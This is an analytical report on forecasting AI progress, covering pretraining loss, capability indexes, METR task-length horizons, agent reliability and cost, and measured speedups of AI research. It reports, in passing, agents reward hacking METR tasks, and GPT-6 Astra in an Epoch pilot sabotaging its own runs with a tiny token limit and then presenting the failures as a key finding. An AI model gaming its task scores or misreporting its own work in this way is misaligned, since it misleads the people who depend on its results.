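The 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 equals more than two and a half years of progress at the rate models without long reasoning had been improving. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, yet it became the main example cited by people who thought scaling had stopped working. News reports in late 2024 had already suggested that companies were no longer getting enough improvement from larger pretraining runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

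GPT-4.5 did about as well as a larger model of its kind should have. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 137.6, about two points above the trend for models without long reasoning and higher than any earlier model of that kind. It disappointed because reasoning models had raised the standard more cheaply. OpenAI could not simply apply the reinforcement learning used for those models to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that reinforcement learning takes a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a larger model, and that good training problems take time to design and collect.

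A shortage of chips also held back larger runs. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 processors at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied about half of them for three months. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Repeating that increase every two years would require computing power to grow tenfold a year, which was unrealistic in You's view. An increase of that size every three years might be feasible, since it would require close to fivefold annual growth.

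### Has progress accelerated?

Since loss misses the gains from later training, forecasters also need a scale built from what finished models can do. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one, so that a model released in 2023 and one released in 2026 can have comparable scores even if no single test suits both. Epoch built a companion index for mathematics that shows how such scales work. It assumes that a model of ability θ answers question j correctly with probability

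1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best match the recorded answers. The units are arbitrary. On both indexes Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line that could bend once, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five could curve upwards at different rates, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve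 can fit almost any past data, so Epoch first fitted each one to only the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the pair of separate lines predicted best across them. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data do not yet show whether the pace changed once or keeps increasing. Extending the two kinds of curve to 2030 would give very different forecasts.

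WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch warns that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

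Using data up to August 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Fourteen points is about the distance from o1 to GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. Extending that trend to mid-November 2026 gave a best score of 168, with a 90 percent interval from 164 to 174. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November put Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch soon reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Fable's score was six points above the trend, or about five months of progress at the trend's pace, but it is weak evidence of a second acceleration because it was at the edge of the interval.

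The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, doubts that AI progress has accelerated across the industry. On this reading, the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's, and it looked industry-wide because OpenAI held the record at the time. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Epoch's scores roughly fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025 and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026, though each score is uncertain by around three points. If each company speeds up once, when it learns to do reinforcement learning at scale, the industry's combined scores will show several bursts of progress even if AI is not speeding up its own development. The rival explanation, that coding agents are speeding up Anthropic's research, depends on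 how much work those agents save.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more basic doubt about the scale. It compares the ECI to IQ because modelling assumptions fix the size of a point, so a rise from 150 to 160 need not equal one from 130 to 140. It also suggests that the ECI and the time horizon may have accelerated together because of a shared measurement fault, since people choose benchmarks with current models' abilities in mind. These problems weaken any claim about exact rates, but they do little to explain why o1 scored so much higher than GPT-4o with the same pretraining loss.

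### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which gave forecasters a different kind of evidence. It measured every model on the same set of code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models are below 0.8. Pachocki proposed using such figures to set limits on development, and in December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response.

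*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under the scaling law, steady growth in compute should make loss fall more and more slowly, so steady growth alone cannot explain the acceleration.

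OpenAI attributes the 2026 drop mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and to a lesser extent to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a version of this explanation that outsiders can partly check. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that it had not yet put into a large run. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

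The earlier losses support this account. GPT-4 reached 0.91 in early 2023, and o3 was still at 0.902 two years later. Most of the slow decline before 2026 therefore came from the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, followed by a long plateau that only GPT-4.5 clearly broke. If 2026 was partly a year of catching up, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the most recent rate. From GPT-3.5 to a recent model at about 0.76, loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year, which is between the two rates that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found.

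Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to emerge when loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. From a loss of 0.76, models would reach that range in five to six months at the 2026 pace, in a little over a year at the long-run average and in about three years at the earlier pace. The timeline therefore depends heavily on the assumed pace, and the 2026 pace, which is the fastest, is based on less than a year of data.

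The measurements have weaknesses too. The test set is small and contains only OpenAI's code, so a model could get better at that company's programming habits without improving as much elsewhere. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even when a model predicts the same text equally well. If tokens became 3 percent longer and OpenAI did not correct for it, the change would hide an improvement of almost 0.03, making the plateau look flatter than it was and exaggerating the contrast with 2026. But the fall in 2026 was more than 0.1, too large for a modest change in token length to explain.

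Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this code, which is E in Hoffmann's formula. If it is 0.6, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.3, the fall removed only about a quarter. OpenAI expects that as models approach this floor, loss will fall more slowly, but smaller falls will bring larger gains in ability.

Pachocki also reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Loss and ability are linked, but only loosely, because reinforcement learning improved over the same years. For example, o3 was far better at mathematics than GPT-4 with almost the same loss. A threshold found in OpenAI's models may not apply to a company that relies more on later training.

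### What could weaken the returns

A shortage of text is the most direct threat to pretraining. According to the scaling formula, if Chinchilla's developers had used ten times the compute to train a larger model on the same text, the loss would have fallen by 0.045, instead of 0.07 with more text as well. A second tenfold increase would have lowered it by another 0.02 instead of 0.05. Epoch projects a training run of 10^29 operations for 2030. By Hoffmann's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run that size would need nearly 600 trillion tokens. In 2024 Epoch estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be several times smaller or larger.

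Developers can train a model on the same text several times, and better methods reduce the amount of text they need. Genewein and colleagues think models may get past the shortage relatively smoothly by training on data from their own activity, in simulations and in the real world. Their argument is most convincing where something outside the model checks the result. Unchecked text from a model mostly repeats what it had already learned, but a check adds new information, as when a program runs or a computer accepts a proof.

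Reinforcement learning produces such checked data, but Toby Ord argues that it is a very inefficient way to learn. In pretraining, the model gets a correction on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens before getting a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information, and longer tasks provide even less information per token. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 show that a few well-chosen bits can improve a model a lot, but the next hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning may still be unaffordable.

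Early growth in reinforcement learning was cheap because it started small. A company that spends 1 percent as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining can increase its reinforcement learning a hundredfold for the price of one more pretraining run. Once spending on the two is equal, they can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post written after GPT-5's release, judged that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in Grok 4. The post argued that if the boost from reinforcement learning stopped soon, it would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Growth in the ECI did not slow over the following year, but renewed pretraining may have made up for weaker growth in reinforcement learning, so the prediction could still prove right about reinforcement learning alone.

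Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of the recent gains didn't come from models thinking for longer. Every extra token of reasoning takes inference compute, so if models improved only this way, users would pay more for each gain and progress would stop when the price became too high. A commenter on the post suggests testing the claim by checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

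Reinforcement learning works best on well-defined, self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to verify. Most benchmarks use such tasks, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In real workplaces, the goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise benchmark scores much faster than it raises the usefulness of AI in management or law. Better pretraining should help with a wider range of work, because it does not depend on grading answers. OpenAI's figures cannot confirm that it has, since they measure only how well the company's models predict code.

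## Measuring agents by the length of the tasks they complete

A benchmark score shows how many problems a model can solve, but not how large a job an agent can finish. METR measures the size of a job by how long it takes a person, and the resulting time horizon has become the main measure of agents' abilities. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and many forecasts extend the trend until agents can do months of work. The trend has held up well so far, but it is much less clear whether it applies to real workplaces, where agents finish far shorter jobs than they do in METR's tests.

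### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The January 2026 version has 228, each with a clear goal that a program can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks are timed by hiring skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. In the original study, METR paid extra for speed or success, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

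METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times human experts took in successful attempts. If one expert takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

METR then runs the agent six times on each task. In each run the agent can use tools and take many steps, up to a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent scored by exploiting a flaw in the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

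P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length in human working time, and h and β are chosen to best fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve passes through 80 percent at a task length 1.39/β doublings below h.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first measured the model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. The gap is 3.4 doublings, so β is about 0.4, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by a third. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the 99 percent horizon would be about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99 percent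 horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### What a two-hour horizon means

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, expressed as the time a person would take to do them. People often mistake it for how long an agent can run alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. An agent can also run for days without achieving anything.

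A developer can't lengthen an agent's time horizon by combining many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

A model with a 50 percent success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. This limits how much retrying helps. If every task were a coin toss, three attempts would give at least one success 87.5 percent of the time. If only the tasks with mixed results are coin tosses, three attempts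 raise the success rate from 50 to about 62 percent, and further attempts can't raise it above 67 percent.

The person in the comparison is also a newcomer. METR's tasks need little background knowledge, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project could be much faster.

### The trend and its error bars

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the 2019 model GPT-2 a horizon of two seconds. GPT-4 reached about four minutes in 2023, and o1 reached about 40 minutes in late 2024. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months.

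In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has more tasks than the previous version and twice as many long ones. By this measure, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. Counting only models released since 2024, the doubling time is 89 days.

Some of this apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. With the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

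Even the larger set was too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Lee reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. To locate the 50 percent point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were longer than eight hours, and METR had timed people on five of those.

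A benchmark in this state is saturated, and analysts' small decisions begin to affect the results. In a March post, METR (2026) explained that fixing a curve-fitting error had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Thin data had been a problem before. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the best models' horizons fell in 2025. A developer could have moved the line noticeably by doing better on a handful of them. But this noise affects the latest reading far more than the long trend. Growth from two seconds to 12 hours takes about 14 doublings, so if the last reading were off by a factor of two, the average doubling time would change by only about 7 percent.

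METR replaced the saturated tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research, using more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The horizon rose from 12 hours in February to around 40 in September, when OpenAI released Astra. That is 1.7 doublings, or one about every four months. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but the harder tasks did not reveal a plateau that the old set might have hidden.

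Forecasts of this measure have had mixed accuracy this year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra recalled predicting a best time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours by February, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. Astra's time horizon of a working week is close to the upper end of the first forecast and well below the second, although stronger models followed in November.

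### From twelve hours to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. At 130 days per doubling, agents would reach month-long tasks in about 16 months, or June 2027. At seven months per doubling, they would take a little over 26 months, until the spring of 2028.

The starting point is as uncertain as the doubling time. At 130 days per doubling, reaching a horizon of one working month would take 22 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, but 6 months if it was 66 hours. As a check, starting from Astra's 40 hours in September 2026, the faster trend again reaches a working month around June 2027.

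These dates are for 50 percent reliability. Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of about four hours in early 2026, and reaching a working month would take 5.4 more doublings. At the faster pace, agents would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability by early 2028.

Some forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, expect the doubling time to shorten. One argument is that capable people can finish projects of almost any length given enough time, so an AI that fully matched them would have no upper limit on its horizon. Steady doubling never produces an unlimited horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential if AI is ever to match people. Another argument is that going from one-month projects to two-month projects requires few new skills, whereas going from one minute to two may require several. An agent that can plan, notice its mistakes and recover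 from them can use those skills on work of any length.

The table shows how much the forecast depends on this. Each entry is the number of years from February 2026 it would take the 50 percent horizon to reach the given length, starting from 12 hours. In the last column, the first doubling takes 130 days and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

| Length of task | Seven months per doubling | 130 days per doubling | Each doubling 10 percent faster |
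|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| One working year | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| A hundred working years | 8.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| No limit | Never | Never | 3.6 |

With the bend, agents can complete month-long tasks about two months sooner. That barely changes the forecast for people who think such agents could automate AI research, but it changes the forecast a great deal for those who think agents will need a horizon of many years.

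It is unclear whether growth in task length is continually accelerating. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. Growth has been faster since then, but when Epoch AI compared different curves, it could not distinguish a one-time increase in pace from continuing acceleration.

An early test at first went against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave GPT-5's 80 percent horizon as 25 minutes. A commenter noted that the curve required four hours by the end of that year and called the result strong evidence against it. Late that year, Opus 4.5 set a new record at 50 percent but reached only 27 minutes at 80 percent. Mythos Preview then reached four hours, only a few months later than the curve required. Some of that jump may come from the change of task set, and a measure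 that can jump so far in a few months is a poor test of which curve is right.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks differ from most jobs in ways that favour agents. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists several differences that METR itself had named: a computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

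The complaint about human times affects the level of the horizon more than the trend. If METR's contractors take three times too long on every task, every model's horizon is three times too long, but the doubling time stays the same. The complaint about realism is harder to answer, because reinforcement learning favours work that a computer can check, so agents may be improving fastest on the kind of task that METR can score.

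METR's own research supports this concern. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that they performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. The summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software, rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

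The horizon also varies widely between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it was about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, price did not predict whether models succeeded, even though a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes. METR does find similar exponential trends in other domains. If the horizon for screen-based work doubles every 130 days, the same pace as software, it lags software by about two years or a little more.

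On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that took people less than 45 minutes. No model completed any task longer than 163 minutes. The agents often finished part of a task, and the strong ones scored between 41 and 54 percent when the benchmark gave partial credit. Extra inference compute mostly led to more partial progress rather than more finished tasks.

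METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so the failure matters more for automating that research than another coding result would.

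Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics, which Epoch graded by the standards it applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22 percent of its runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models.

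Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, and again none met the standard. Work that is two-thirds right can still save time if correcting it is quicker than starting from scratch, but an employer cannot yet leave the whole task to a model.

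### OpenAI's success rates and Naam's argument

The best evidence from real AI research is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which estimates how often the company's agents completed, without human help, the tasks researchers gave them. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

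The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. The table also includes two figures from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
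| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Results vary similarly across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports completion rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure between August and October. Agents did worst at a kind of software engineering, the field in which METR finds the longest horizons. This may be because OpenAI's systems depend on a lot of knowledge that only its engineers have, but the published figures cannot confirm that.

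These measurements are also less rigorous than METR's. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, explained that an AI classifier judged success and that estimated human time was a proxy for difficulty. The analysis excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, and it found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rise would overstate the improvement if they learned to pick tasks that suit agents, and understate it if they became more ambitious.

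In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated agents. His measure is the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time, which is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google.

Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate what METR's test would show for current models. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the index goes with one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. By this estimate, the forecasts are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the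 forecasts implied.

Forecasters can reply that they expected a gap. Naam acknowledges that METR knew an expert in a particular field could be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers it timed. *AI 2027* had also warned that benchmark times and real working times might differ greatly. Forecasters can add that exponential growth closes large gaps quickly, which Naam also accepts. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take less than two years at 130 days each. The gap alone therefore does not rule out AI that transforms research within a few years, and Naam's case also depends on real-world growth being slower.

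A rough calculation suggests that agents inside OpenAI improved much faster at 50 percent reliability than at 80 percent. It assumes that OpenAI's two groups of tasks have typical lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and that METR's logistic curve applies. On those assumptions, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months, which is almost as fast as METR's trend. The 80 percent horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes. The 80 percent figures are shaky because each curve has only two points, but they agree well with Naam's.

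Unclear requests could explain part of the difference. If 15 percent of requests failed for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the rest to succeed 80 percent of the time overall, but only 59 percent to succeed 50 percent of the time. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and the result is sensitive to the size of the adjustment. But real work includes unclear requests, and employees are expected to notice them and ask for clarification. Naam is therefore right that an hour in METR's measure is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's job, but the claim that real-world progress is much slower holds only at the 80 percent standard.

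### Reliability and the cost of long runs

The right standard depends on how easily someone can detect a failure. An agent that speeds up a program half the time is useful because a quick test shows whether it worked, but one that spoils half of its month-long experiments without anyone noticing is not. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the time horizon's 50 percent threshold is a low bar, and that there are no data at 95 or 99 percent to show that those curves will keep rising.

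In 2025 Toby Ord proposed a simple model that would fill the gap. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate has a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would then complete half of all 12-hour tasks and a quarter of all 24-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would be 3.9 hours and its 99 percent horizon about ten minutes. For the same agent, METR's logistic curve, with the slope calculated above for Opus 4.5, gives an 80 percent horizon of 67 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of 17 seconds. The two curves agree at 50 percent but differ by a factor of almost 40 at 99 percent.

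In February 2026 Ord reported that an agent's risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. Agents may become less likely to fail once they have found a workable approach, or the tasks they haven't failed within the first hour may have been easier to begin with. GPT-5's results suggest the second explanation, since it is certain to succeed at some tasks and certain to fail at others. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these explanations but time-horizon curves cannot. It cites a preprint by Pranay Mahendrakar that compares three models of agent failure and finds that the choice of model hardly affects the trend at 50 percent reliability but changes every forecast at high reliability. Forecasts of when agents will complete month-long tasks at 99 percent reliability therefore deserve very little weight.

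Cost is another limit, since an agent that can finish a long task may still be more expensive than a person. METR's "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes, is the budget below which an agent achieves more improvement than a human expert for the same money, and above which it achieves less. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a volunteer contest to speed up model training. People needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

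The agents could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The cost of human work is very uncertain, and METR started the agents from an already highly optimised program, which left few easy gains. Still, $3,300 pays for only 22 hours of human work at about $150 an hour, and in METR's earlier tests agents also beat people on small budgets and fell behind on large ones.

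The median OpenAI researcher nevertheless used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the list prices that outside customers pay, up 62 percent from September. The heaviest users, the top tenth, each used at least $23,000 worth a day. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $2,400 would pay two engineers for an eight-hour day.

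## How much agents already speed up AI research

Estimates of how much AI speeds up the people who build software and AI systems range from a small slowdown to a twelvefold speedup. Researchers call this factor uplift, and an uplift of 2x means work goes twice as fast. Many of the estimates are compatible because some describe a single coding job and others describe a whole company.

### From one task to the rate of progress

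Agents can speed up AI research at four levels: a single task, such as writing the code for an experiment; the amount a person gets done in a week; a company's search for better training methods; and the improvement of the company's models, which is what matters for timelines. The speedup usually shrinks from each level to the next, because each new level includes something that agents don't speed up.

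If a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding, an agent that makes coding ten times as fast cuts the week's work to 22 hours, because the other 20 hours of work remain. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster coding doesn't supply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes for simplicity that labour and experimental compute matter equally, which makes research output proportional to the square root of labour when compute is fixed. Better methods are also only one source of better models. If growth in training compute supplied half of past progress and continues as before, only the half that came from better methods speeds up.

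| Quantity | Calculation | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| One task (coding) | Assumed | 10x |
| One researcher's output | 40 hours ÷ 22 hours | 1.8x |
| The company's research output | √1.8 | 1.35x |
| The rate of AI progress | ½ + ½ × 1.35 | 1.17x |

Even if coding took no time, the last figure would be only 1.21x. To go much higher, AI would also have to speed up the rest of the researcher's week, including reading results and deciding what to try next.

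### METR's trials with developers

METR measured the first of these quantities in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, so differences in difficulty should roughly average out. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

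The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. A job that would have taken an hour without AI actually took them 71 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken 48. Outside economists had predicted a 39 percent time saving, and outside machine-learning researchers had predicted 38 percent.

The slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current agents, because the tools are well out of date and people who know a project that thoroughly have less to gain from help than most. The mistaken beliefs still matter, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speedup.

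METR then repeated the trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI cut task time by an estimated 18 percent for the original group and 4 percent for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals included a small slowdown, and the original group's also included a saving of 38 percent. In February, METR (2026) concluded that these estimates did not reliably measure AI's current effect, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI.

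METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers in its trial held back tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot. This can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 80 percent of the time on five of them and 10 percent on the rest. The true saving across all ten is 45 percent, but if the developer keeps the first five out of the trial, METR measures 10 percent.

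Two other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join. Some developers also ran several agents at once, so the time they recorded for each task no longer measured how much of their own time it took. A developer who supervises three one-hour tasks at once spends about 20 minutes on each.

METR believes AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than the raw data suggest. It has also tried to estimate the speedup without a control group. METR's *Notes* lists an analysis of 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from its technical staff. This method can give only an upper bound, because people hand agents some jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and doing those jobs faster saves them no time.

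### What staff report about themselves

Surveys don't require finding people who will work without AI, but they rely on respondents' guesses. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. For example, someone who builds a dashboard in two hours instead of six works three times as fast, but if the dashboard is worth only three hours of ordinary work, they produce 1.5 times as much value.

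Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains with each new model. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a forum thread by wunan. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanies the model, gives an estimate of around 4x. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model put their uplift at about 12x on average by October 2026, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

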